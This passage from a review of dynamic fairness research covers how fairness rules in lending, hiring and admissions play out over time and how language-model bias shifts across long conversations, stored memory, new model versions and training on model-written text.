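- In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which also used credit data for Black and white borrowers, equal opportunity improved both groups. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but eventually left both groups better off.
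- In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), gaps in true positive rates shrank steadily over repeated rounds of lending.
- *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simple lending simulation, with scores from 1 to 10, as an illustration of how fairness rules designed for a single moment fail in the long term.

The shrinking gaps in *Systemic Fairness* are less reassuring than they seem. Repayment raised an applicant's quality score and default lowered it, so good and bad risks moved further apart and models could more easily recognise the people who would repay. The gaps therefore shrank partly because some borrowers' scores had fallen after they defaulted.

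Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, offer an explanation for why the same rule can have opposite effects. They track the share of each group that is qualified, which changes because people respond to decisions. If α_t is that share in round t, then:

α_{t+1} = α_t × (chance that a qualified person stays qualified) + (1 − α_t) × (chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified)

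Both chances depend on whether the person was accepted. Acceptance might give people a "leg-up", through better resources or encouragement. Or it might reduce their motivation to work at staying or becoming qualified. Suppose that the probabilities of being qualified in the next round are as follows:

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Qualified and refused | 70% | 90% |
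| Unqualified and accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Unqualified and refused | 20% | 40% |

If a lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, the leg-up figures produce an equilibrium in which about 63% of the group is qualified. If a fairness rule makes the lender accept 90% and 40% instead, the qualified share at equilibrium rises to 70%. With the lack-of-motivation figures, the same change lowers that share from 58% to 53%.

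Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the groups respond differently to decisions but that equally qualified members of different groups look the same to the lender. If the leg-up effect dominates, both demographic parity and equal opportunity reduce the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, both rules leave the gap unchanged or widen it. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other.

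The result changes if the lender's information is biased. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores than unqualified members of the other. Under the leg-up effect and a further condition on profits, equal opportunity reduces the gap without reversing it. Demographic parity may reduce the gap or reverse it. When equally qualified people from the two groups have different scores, either rule can also create a gap in qualifications between groups that would have become equally qualified without it.

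Some populations never reach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation based on COMPAS records in which people with a higher predicted risk of reoffending were more likely to be jailed. When they assumed that jail reduced reoffending, reoffending rates kept oscillating in 29% of the settings they tried. A high rate led to more jail, which lowered the rate. The lower rate then led to less jail, and the rate rose again. The result of a single test in such a system would depend on the year it was run.

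Lending rules also cannot close every gap between groups. With the leg-up figures above, refusing everyone would leave 40% of a group qualified and accepting everyone would leave 80%. If the other group could never fall below 85%, no choice of thresholds would make the groups equal. Making them equal would require changing how people respond, for instance by training borrowers or supporting people the lender refuses. Zhang and colleagues prove that increasing any of the four probabilities raises the share of a group that is qualified in the long run.

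They acknowledge that these probabilities can be extremely hard to measure, and that in some cases small changes in them reverse the conclusion. Their experiments used real records only for the starting point and simulated everything that followed. The theorems are most useful for identifying what a lender would need to know before expecting a fairness rule to narrow a gap.

### A temporary rule with lasting effects

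The examples so far concern decisions that pass a fairness test and later turn out badly. By contrast, Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, describe how a rule that some would consider unfair in the short term can lead to lasting equality.

In this model, workers decide how much to invest in education before looking for a job. A group has a good reputation if a large share of its members have recently performed well at work, and investing costs less for members of such a group. The two groups in the model have the same distribution of ability, but one starts with a worse reputation, perhaps because of past discrimination. Its members face higher costs, so they invest less.

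If employers ignore group membership and hire whoever has invested most, they treat people with equal investments equally, so every hiring decision passes a test of individual fairness. But they also hire fewer people from the group with the worse reputation, which keeps its reputation low and makes it harder for its members to invest, so the inequality can continue indefinitely.

Hu and Chen's intervention requires employers to hire the same proportion of each group at the entry level, but lets them hire whomever they like in the permanent labour market that follows. The rule gives people from the disadvantaged group a chance to build good records, which improve the group's reputation and make it cheaper for the next generation to invest. In the resulting equilibrium, equal shares of both groups perform well, so employers hire equal proportions even without the rule. Under some market conditions,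 this leaves some people better off and no one worse off than under group-blind hiring.

During the transition, an employer may turn down someone from the better-placed group in favour of someone with less education. That decision would fail a test of individual fairness, even though it is part of a process that makes hiring more equal for everyone who comes later. Whether those later gains justify the harm to the person turned down is an ethical question outside the scope of the model.

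Hu and Chen's result does not contradict that of Liu and colleagues. In the labour model, entry-level jobs improve conditions for a whole group, whereas in the lending model, a bad loan damages the borrower's score. Hu and Chen's favourable result depends on the groups having equal abilities and on reputation affecting the cost of education. Applying it to a lender whose new borrowers mostly default would be risky.

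### When more fairness costs the lender nothing

Fairness rules usually appear to reduce profit when tested on past data, because they require decisions that a profit-maximising lender would not make. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines whether this reduction persists once the decisions have changed the population. It compares lending policies that give fairness a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means the lender cares only about its own losses. Each policy is the best one for its weight on the original data. The paper then simulates one round of changes to people's scores under each policy and measures the lender's loss and the unfairness again.

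The main theorem concerns a "Rawlsian" kind of fairness, which reduces the burden on the worst-off group without lowering anyone's chance of a loan. It applies when accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused them. Then, for every very small fairness weight, some larger weight is at least as good for both the lender and the applicants after deployment, and strictly better for one of them.

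A loan that loses money on average can still be worth making if repaying it makes the applicant more likely to repay the next one. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, so it breaks even when an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. A loan to an applicant with a 79% chance loses an average of 0.05. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, the bank would expect to earn 0.25 on a second loan. The bank can refuse a second loan if the applicant defaults on the first, so the option to make one is worth 79% of 0.25, or about 0.20. That is more than the 0.05 lost on the first loan, but the test data would show only the loss.

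The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using the same 2003 credit data. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50, while a bad loan cost the lender five times what a good one earned. Each row of this table gives the smallest fairness weight for which no larger weight would be better after deployment, and the approximate score that Black applicants would need for a loan at that weight.

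| Points for repaying | Smallest sensible fairness weight | Score that Black applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change across these weights. A larger reward for repaying therefore strengthened the case for giving fairness more weight.

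The result was different when fairness meant equal rejection rates. The lender could reduce the gap by refusing more white applicants, and at a fairness weight of about 0.4 it had raised their threshold from around 600 to 700. White applicants were the majority, so these refusals cost the lender more than it gained from Black applicants, and its loss after deployment was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

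This is compatible with the harm that Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies cover changes of different sizes. A lender with a break-even point of about 83% can lower its threshold somewhat and still lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 2/3, who gain on average. Demographic parity may require it to lower the threshold much further. In the earlier example, raising group B's approval rate from 10% to 30% helped the group, but raising it to 60% harmed it.

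The comparison also leaves out the lender's losses in the round that changed the scores, because it measures losses only after that round. Those losses are tiny for an applicant just below the break-even point but could be large if the threshold falls by 100 points.

A further simulation shows that a lender's accuracy can improve while its borrowers become worse off. The researchers assumed that scores could only fall, by 150 points after each default, and judged the lender by its accuracy. Increasing the fairness weight made more Black applicants default, so their chances of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved because it was now right to refuse more of them, but its lending losses did not improve. Anyone who monitored only accuracy and approval rates would have seen progress on both and missed the harm to borrowers.

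### Inequality between identical groups

All of these models begin with some difference between the groups, but Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) assume none in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*. Two equally large groups compete for a limited number of college places over many generations. Each person is either a high type, with strong prospects of success, or a low type. The college admits high types first and gives high types from both groups the same chance of a place. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only deterministic rule that is meritocratic, fills every place and admits equally qualified people from both groups at equal rates.

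Attending college makes a person's successor in the next generation more likely to be a high type. Suppose the probability is 80% for people who attend and 30% for people who don't. The college has places for 30% of the whole population. By luck, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are currently high types. Two thirds of the high types in each group get a place, so equal opportunity holds exactly, but group A gets more places because it has more high types. In the next generation, about 47% of group A and 43% of group B are high types. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to about 3, and it will keep shrinking until chance creates a new one.

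Chance matters most in small populations. If two groups of 100 were equal in one generation, luck alone would open a gap of at least 6 points in the next about one time in three. In groups of 10,000, a typical gap would be about 0.6 points. Gaps last longer if college makes a bigger difference to people's prospects, but on average they disappear, as long as nothing else favours the group that happens to be ahead.

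Pokharel and colleagues then add an "affinity advantage", which makes members of whichever group is ahead slightly more likely to be high types, perhaps because they know more successful people who can help them. If this adds 5 percentage points in the example, and the groups are too large for luck to reverse the lead, the gap settles at about 7 points instead of closing. One group permanently keeps a lead it gained by chance, even though the groups began with identical prospects and the college's decisions were fair in every generation. In a more realistic simulation, where merit was a continuous score, small affinity advantages also produced lasting gaps.

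This seems to be the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise, because it does not rely on a biased starting point, a bad prediction or an unsuitable metric. It's less clear that the college is to blame, since the affinity advantage comes from social networks outside the college. Whether the resulting disparity counts as bias depends on whether the college has a duty to offset it. In the model, chance can create a gap again at any time, which suggests that reaching equality once is not enough.

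### Criteria for a whole period

If fairness at each step is not enough, researchers need a criterion that covers the whole period. Gohar and colleagues describe several, including return parity, which Chi and others proposed in 2021. It treats each group's experience as a Markov decision process, in which a decision produces a benefit now and changes the group's state for the next round. The return to group g is its expected total benefit:

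η_g = the expected value of R₀ + γ × R₁ + γ² × R₂ + …

R_t is the benefit in round t, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later benefits. **Return parity** requires the difference in returns to be no larger than a chosen tolerance ε:

|η_A − η_B| ≤ ε

Suppose group A's benefits over three rounds are 1, 1 and 1, and group B's are 0, 1 and 2. Both total 3 without discounting. If γ is 0.9, group A's return is 2.71 and group B's is 2.52, because group B's benefits come later. The difference of 0.19 satisfies return parity if ε is 0.2 but violates it if ε is 0.1.

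The effect of return parity depends on how the benefit, R, is defined. If R is the number of loans, a bank can satisfy return parity by giving one group many loans that end in default. If R is the bank's profit, the criterion equalises what the bank earns from each group, which may have little to do with what the groups gain. Defining R as the change in credit score would be closer to the concern in Liu and colleagues' model, but it would miss other effects of a loan.

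To calculate returns in advance, a bank must know each group's starting position and how every possible decision would change people's circumstances in later rounds. A test set can provide the starting position. Learning the effects of decisions requires data on what happened to people afterwards, including those the bank refused, and a way to separate the effects of the bank's decisions from other causes.

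Even the bank's record of past disparities may be misleading, because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* therefore distinguishes true disparity from observed disparity. A bank that trains a policy to keep observed disparity small over many rounds could still end up with a much larger true disparity.

The worst moment in a period may also matter more than the total. *FairSense* includes a **maximum increase in unfairness**:

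maximum increase = the largest of F(s₁), F(s₂), …, F(s_k) − F(s₁)

Here F(s_i) is the unfairness at step i of a simulated run. If one lender's successive gaps are 2, 8, 6 and 4 points and another's are 2, 6, 6 and 6, the increase over the first gap averages 3 points across the four steps for both. The largest increase is 6 points for the first lender and 4 for the second, so a regulator that wanted to prevent severe unfairness would prefer the second. The simulation needs a model of how the population responds, and its results are only as reliable as that model.

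Other criteria need less information about the future. **Equal improvability**, which Guldogan and others proposed in 2022, requires that the same share of the people a model refuses in each group be able to qualify with limited effort. Suppose a bank refuses 40 people in group A and 50 in group B, and sets the effort limit at a 20-point increase in credit score. If 10 of those refused in group A and 5 in group B are within 20 points of the threshold, the shares are 25% and 10%, and the bank fails the test.

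A bank could calculate these shares from its current applicants without predicting what they will do. But it would have to assume that the threshold will not change and that gaining 20 points takes the same effort in both groups. Someone with irregular work may need much longer to raise a score by 20 points than someone with a steady salary. If so, two applicants who are equally far from the threshold would not have the same chance of reaching it.

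## Changing bias in language models

The third premise behind a single test is that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. This is reasonable for a credit model that nobody updates, since the same application gets the same score in January and in December. It is riskier for a language model, because each reply depends on the model's whole context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. In use, the context can contain the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and notes from earlier conversations, whereas bias tests often supply little more than a single question.

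A language model's bias can change after such a test when a conversation grows longer, an assistant stores information about its user, the developer releases a new version, or later models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Longer conversations and stored information do not change the model's weights. One could object that they therefore change only the model's inputs and not its bias, since a model with fixed weights is a fixed function of its context.

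### Disposition and bias in use

Assessing the objection requires a distinction. A model's **disposition** is the full rule that determines how likely it is to give each possible reply in each possible context. The weights fix this rule, together with settings such as how much randomness the developer allows. Its **bias in use** is the gap between groups in the contexts that actually arise. If g(c) is the gap in context c, and C_t is the mix of contexts at time t, then:

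bias in use at time t = the average of g(c) for c drawn from C_t

A hypothetical assistant suggests salaries 2% lower for women than for equally qualified men when it has no stored notes about the user, and 10% lower when it does. At launch it has no notes on anyone, so the gap is 2%. A year later, 80% of requests come with notes, and the average gap is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. Women now get much worse advice, even though the assistant's disposition hasn't changed. How closely real models resemble this example depends on how much g(c) varies between contexts.

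### Bias that comes and goes in a conversation

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's bias reply by reply through a conversation. It used 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional", divided equally among age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given a stereotype and asked questions related to it, with instructions to avoid slurs and explicit stereotypes, and it based each follow-up on the tested model's last answer. The tested model received only the conversation. GPT-4o-mini also judged every reply, counting it as biased if it endorsed the stereotype or treated it as normal or justified.

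When the researchers asked six models a single direct question about each stereotype, 2% to 13% of replies were biased, depending on the model. The rate was 3% for Gemma 3, 4% for Llama 3.1 and 13% for Qwen 3. In five-turn conversations, at least one reply was biased in 20% of dialogues with Gemma 3, 19% with Llama 3.1 and 18% with Qwen 3. Extending the conversations to ten turns raised this share by 8 to 11 percentage points across the six models, because some dialogues had their first biased reply after turn five.

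However, the share of biased replies at each turn did not rise steadily. Long runs of biased replies were rare, and in 5% to 10% of dialogues, depending on the model, bias disappeared and later returned.

A constant risk would produce much the same pattern. If every reply had a 4% chance of being biased, 18% of conversations would contain a biased reply within five turns and 34% within ten. Bias would first appear after turn five in about 15% of conversations, and it would disappear and return in about 5%. The results could therefore occur even if the models don't become more biased as a conversation goes on. But they show that the rate for single replies understates a user's chance of encountering bias in a long conversation.

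Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, can also make bias seem to come and go, for example when it wrongly labels one reply in the middle of a biased run as unbiased. When three of the researchers labelled 125 replies, the agreement between their majority verdict and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so there could be many such errors. Every conversation was also about a stereotype, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary use.

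The user's behaviour seems to matter more than the number of turns. Hida and colleagues ran the same models on FairMT-Bench, an older test in which the user's five messages follow a script regardless of the replies. In one script, the user states misinformation about a group in the early turns and probes for bias in the last. This script produced bias in 84% to 98% of dialogues with five of the models, and in 38% with the sixth, Phi-4. The ranking of models also changed. Olmo 3 did relatively badly on the scripts and better in the responsive conversations, while Gemma 3 did the reverse. A developer who chose between them using one kind of test could easily pick the worse model for another kind of use.

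### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that a model's behaviour tends to settle during a long conversation rather than stray further and further from where it began, as people often expect. They used three open-weight models to simulate customers who were shopping or booking flights, and gave each customer a goal. They measured drift at every turn as the difference between the model's probabilities for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that they used as a reference for behaviour consistent with the goal.

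They then fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

change in drift = a + b × current drift

If b is negative, drift tends to shrink when it is above −a ÷ b and grow when it is below. With a = 2 and b = −0.2, for example, drift would settle around 10. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, the estimated level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns four and seven lowered this to 17.6. Drift also stayed within limits in a separate eight-turn task, where the user made increasingly contradictory demands about writing style.

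This evidence has some weaknesses. The conversations were short, and measurement error alone tends to make b negative, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The study also measured departure from a user's goal rather than differences between social groups, and a model that loses track of a task, such as booking a flight, is not necessarily treating anyone unfairly.

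Even so, the result is consistent with Hida and colleagues' conversations, in which bias did not rise steadily, and it gives a reason not to assume that bias must keep growing. If social bias behaves the same way, a tester could let conversations run until the gap stops changing and measure it then. A stable gap can still be large, and it may differ from the gap in the first reply.

### Prejudice in long-term memory

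An assistant with long-term memory can carry the contents of one conversation into later ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user asked ordinary test questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudice. It might add a complaint blaming some group for a setback, patronising concern for the group, or a stereotype presented as a statistical fact. The question remained answerable, and the assistant stored the whole exchange.

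The researchers paused the simulation for an audit before the first exchange and after every 20 exchanges. The assistant scored people from 0 to 100 in scenarios such as predicting pay or judging creditworthiness, where only a demographic detail differed. It could consult its memory during the audit, but the audit did not alter that memory. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. With two groups, this is half the difference between their averages, so averages of 60 and 66 would give a bias of 3.

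Of the six models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed nearly flat even when many questions contained prejudice. Bias grew more in the large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Llama 3.2 3B, which is far smaller, changed much less than they did. Figures for two of the models, with 30% of questions altered, show how much the memory software matters too:

| Memory software | DeepSeek-V3.1: rise in bias after 80 exchanges | With tagging | Claude Haiku 3: rise in bias after 80 exchanges | With tagging |
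|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With only two groups, a rise of 5.65 would mean the gap between them had grown by 11.3 points out of 100. The same model's rise with Letta was less than a third as large. With LangMem, Claude Haiku 3 did no better than DeepSeek-V3.1, so the advantage of closed models is less general than it appears in the overall comparison.

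Ma and colleagues attribute that advantage to stricter safety training, and the small model's stability to its weaker ability to pick up cues from context. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested only one small model, which differed from the others in more than size. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also replaced the three closed models with newer ones, whose curves may differ.

"Tagging" in the table is the researchers' remedy, in which a separate model with no memory of its own inspects the stored passages that the assistant retrieves and attaches a warning to any that seem prejudiced. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, tagging roughly halved the growth in bias. With Llama 3.2 3B as the inspector, it had little effect, and in three of the six combinations of model and memory software, bias grew more than with no remedy. A fixed instruction to stay neutral was also weak,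 reducing the growth with LangMem by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3.

Prejudice about one group often affected decisions about others. When the researchers injected a single type of bias, the gaps in other domains increased in 70% of the combinations they checked, compared with roughly half expected by chance. For example, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable were often associated with harsher treatment of racial minorities in hiring. Prejudice about age tended instead to reduce the other gaps, perhaps because those stories were mostly about speed and efficiency. A test that covered only the kind of prejudice a user had expressed would miss these effects.

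The experiment shows what can happen when a user keeps supplying prejudice, but it does not measure how often real users do so. Prejudice in 30% of all requests would be a high rate.

Memory can also affect a model immediately, without accumulating. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu et al., 2026) used 422 open-ended questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, and compared models' reasoning with and without one stored fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. It sorted each step of the written reasoning into categories of value, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. In all four models tested, the stored facts changed the sequence of categories more than meaningless additions like extra punctuation did, by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations on one measure. Being transgender and having a disability were among the facts with the largest effects.

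The final answers often remained plausible, so a test of the answers alone could miss the change in reasoning. But the study only compared each answer with one produced without memory and did not compare groups of users. If every stored fact disturbed the reasoning equally and harmlessly, there would be drift without bias. Fang and colleagues therefore treat their results as a warning sign rather than direct evidence of harm.

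### Agents that seem unbiased on their own

The clearest case of hidden bias comes from a game in which agents pick letters of the alphabet. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each round, two random agents picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could remember its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention the wider group. Even so, each group agreed on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent.

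Agents with an empty memory chose evenly between two equivalent letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Half the groups of these agents would therefore be expected to settle on each letter, but the groups favoured M. The other three models also developed a collective preference for one letter.

Ashery and colleagues traced this to particular memories:

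| Round | What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50.8% |
| 2 | One round (average over the possible memories) | 48.7% |
| 3 | Two rounds (average over the likeliest memories) | 56.3% |

By the third round, the model had begun to favour M over Q. An agent that had failed to match by playing M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this made successful matches on M more common, which gave more agents memories that favoured M. This bias was so strong in Llama 3.1 that groups in which every agent already used Q switched to M without outside pressure.

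Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results look the same as data leakage, in which a model reproduces something from its training data. The game is a classic, so the training data may describe how it ends. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models, which would be hard to explain by leakage alone. The source of the bias matters less for testing, because the bias was undetectable in an agent with an empty memory and clear in an agent that had played two rounds.

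"Bias" here means a preference between letters, and nobody is wronged when a group settles on M. Ashery and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether preferences about gender or race emerge in the same way. The models they tested (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are also several generations old.

### The fixed-weights objection

The letter game supports the objection in one respect. Before anyone played a round, Llama 3.1 was already disposed to prefer M when given certain memories. The game produced the memories that revealed this preference, but a researcher could have found it by giving a single agent the right memory. Similarly, Ma and colleagues reduced bias by changing what a model read, without changing its weights. It would therefore be misleading to say that conversations or memories teach these models a new bias in the way that retraining can.

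If an assistant picks up a user's prejudice and applies it to job candidates, the developer also shares responsibility with the user, because the model was already disposed to respond to prejudiced material in that way.

But a fixed disposition does not guarantee that one test is enough. A test on isolated prompts measures g(c) only where the context contains little beyond the question. Its result would carry over to later use if the gap were the same in every context, but the evidence from memory and from the letter game suggests that it varies. If it does, the tester needs to know which contexts will arise and test a representative sample of them.

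Testing every context is impossible. Even in the letter game with ten letters, each remembered round has 100 possible combinations of the agent's choice and its partner's, so a memory of five rounds has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible contents. Real conversations have far more. The likely contexts are also hard to list in advance, because they depend partly on what the model said earlier. Testers have to run the conversations, or let the agents interact, to find out where they lead.

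Even if a model's disposition is constant, as the objection holds, something important can still change. The lender whose approval gap grew to 15 points when one group's incomes fell also had a fixed rule. It would be accurate to call the lender's disposition constant, but that would be of little use to the people it refused.

### New versions under the same name

When a developer releases a new version, the disposition itself changes, so the objection no longer applies. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, tested the common assumption that newer models are fairer. They asked 12 models to invent diverse user profiles, 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. Every profile included a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

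The audit measured how closely identity went with social position. Its statistic, Cramér's V, is 0 if two characteristics are unrelated and 1 if they are as closely related as possible:

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × m))

Here n is the number of profiles, χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two characteristics were unrelated, and m is one less than the number of categories in the characteristic with fewer categories. Suppose a model invents 100 men, of whom 60 are engineers and 40 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 40 are engineers and 60 are nurses. Then χ² is 8, m is 1, and V is √(8 ÷ 200) = 0.2. Because the standard for a high value depends on the number of categories, Cao and colleagues rescaled the values so that anything above 1 counts as very high.

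The rescaled scores for five successive OpenAI models were:

| Association | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 pairs | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Sexual orientation and occupation | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Gender and occupation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
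| Gender and social class | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The average fell twice and then rose to its highest level. Four of the 16 pairs involve names, which might be a special case because names carry information about people. Without those pairs, the averages are 0.73, 0.62, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.85, so the pattern is much the same. Size did not predict the result either. The smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, scored 0.71, well below the full version.

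A score can rise without an old stereotype becoming stronger. On average, GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models gave IT jobs to about 4% of the lesbian characters they generated, while GPT-5 gave them to 22%. This new association is hardly a traditional stereotype. The score measures how well a character's identity predicts their life, and someone still has to judge which associations are unfair.

OpenAI has since superseded all five models, and its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in November 2026. The scores therefore don't show how biased its current models are. They are still a good reason for a company that tested a product on GPT-4o to test it again after moving to a later model, even if the company changed nothing else.

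### Training on text that models wrote

New language models learn partly from the internet, which contains more and more text and images that earlier models produced. A model's mistakes can therefore become its successor's training data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated this with images, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained chains of image generators and chains of classifiers, in which each generation learned from the outputs of the one before. Over the generations, the image generators converged on the majority. When they combined both kinds of chain on the celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data.

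Wyllie and colleagues also reduced the unfairness by selecting each batch of training data to represent every combination of group and label. *Data Feedback Loops*, by Taori and Hashimoto (2023), finds that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. If 70% of the surgeons in the data are men, a model that makes 70% of its surgeons men passes on the same imbalance. But if the model always chooses the more likely option, all its surgeons are men, and the next model trained on its outputs gets no examples of women surgeons.

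In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly tested what happens with language models, a question neither earlier result settles. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies covering 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and trained on them. In one version, it continued the openings of real biographies, so about half of each text was its own. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. A control model kept training on the real biographies.

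To measure bias, the researchers gave each model real biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared how often it was right about men and about women in each profession, then combined the 28 gaps into one figure by taking the square root of their average square. In percentage points, the results were:

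| Further rounds of training | Real biographies | Own continuations of real openings | Own complete biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The control shows that extra training alone did not widen the gap. In the first round of training on the model's own continuations, the gap grew by 2.7 points, but the model's score on a general knowledge test only fell from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer tracking only that score would not have noticed a problem.

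In the model that wrote complete biographies, the gap between men and women peaked in the second round and then returned almost to where it began, so bias does not always keep growing. The gap probably narrowed because the model was losing the ability to tell professions apart for both men and women. By the fifth round, its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on the general knowledge test had dropped to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

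The individual results behind the averages are also noisy. In the model that continued real openings, male nurses were at first 9 points less likely than female nurses to be recognised as nurses, and later 43 points less likely, which fits the stereotype. But the gap for rappers shrank, and the gap for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's between the last two rounds. Because the results vary this much, the general rise is more trustworthy than the result for any one profession or round.

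Proskurina and colleagues also trained a new copy of the original model in each round, using the latest artificial biographies. The gap still reached 17.9 points after five rounds with continued openings and 18.9 with complete biographies, so artificial text can widen it even when errors do not build up in one model's weights. The experiment used a very small model and only biographies, whereas developers of large models can filter artificial text and mix it with human writing. Earlier work that the paper cites found that keeping enough human data can prevent or limit the general decline in quality, but these experiments did not test whether it also stops the gap from widening.

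## Whether dynamic bias is a distinct kind of bias

A gap between groups can change after a test because of a recession, a feedback loop or the notes an AI assistant keeps about its user. Such changes might involve a distinct kind of bias, or just ordinary bias measured too early. Testing more often should be enough if the bias is ordinary, but otherwise even frequent tests could miss part of what is unfair.

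*Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022) offers a philosophical argument for treating dynamic bias as a distinct kind of bias, though it doesn't use the term. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks claim that people should directly judge trajectories, the whole sequences of states that a system and the affected population pass through, instead of judging separate moments and adding up the results.

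### The argument for judging trajectories

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Research on fair machine learning is static and local. It judges a model by its statistics on a fixed dataset, and it considers one decision-maker at a time.
2. Two situations with the same statistics can develop in completely different ways and need opposite remedies.
3. A method that uses only those statistics will recommend the same remedy for both situations, so it will be wrong about at least one.
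4. Judging the decision procedure and ignoring its results does not solve the problem.
5. People should therefore judge the trajectory itself.

Researchers have done much more work on long-term fairness since then, but most research is still static, as *Energy Shields for Fairness* noted.

The complaint that research is "local" is separate. Fazelpour and colleagues cite a simulation by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton of a job market in which only some employers follow a version of demographic parity. Candidates choose where to apply based on whom each kind of employer has hired. Compliant and non-compliant employers can end up looking equally fair on the metric. In an invented example, a compliant employer gets 50 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and hires 30% of each. Most of group B has stopped applying to a non-compliant employer, which gets 100 applications from group A and 10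 from group B, and also hires 30% of each. Both satisfy demographic parity, but the compliant employer has hired 30 people from group B and the other has hired 3.

The claim that the same statistics can go with different dynamics is well supported, at least in models. Fazelpour and colleagues' examples include the lending model of Liu and colleagues, in which the same fairness rule can help or harm a group. Another example uses real admissions data for a graduate programme in computer science. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley studied models that may not use an applicant's gender but must select men and women at equal rates. Such models achieve parity through stand-ins for gender, such as the applicant's subfield. Applicants in human–computer interaction, which has a better gender balance, gained. Applicants in male-dominated subfields lost, so the rule hurt women in the subfields that had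 the fewest of them. It also gave everyone a reason to misreport their preferred subfield, and if enough applicants did, the rule would no longer produce parity.

This does not show that researchers must judge trajectories as wholes. If static tests give too little information about later harms, researchers could collect more data, judge each later moment and add up the results. Fazelpour and colleagues have two main replies.

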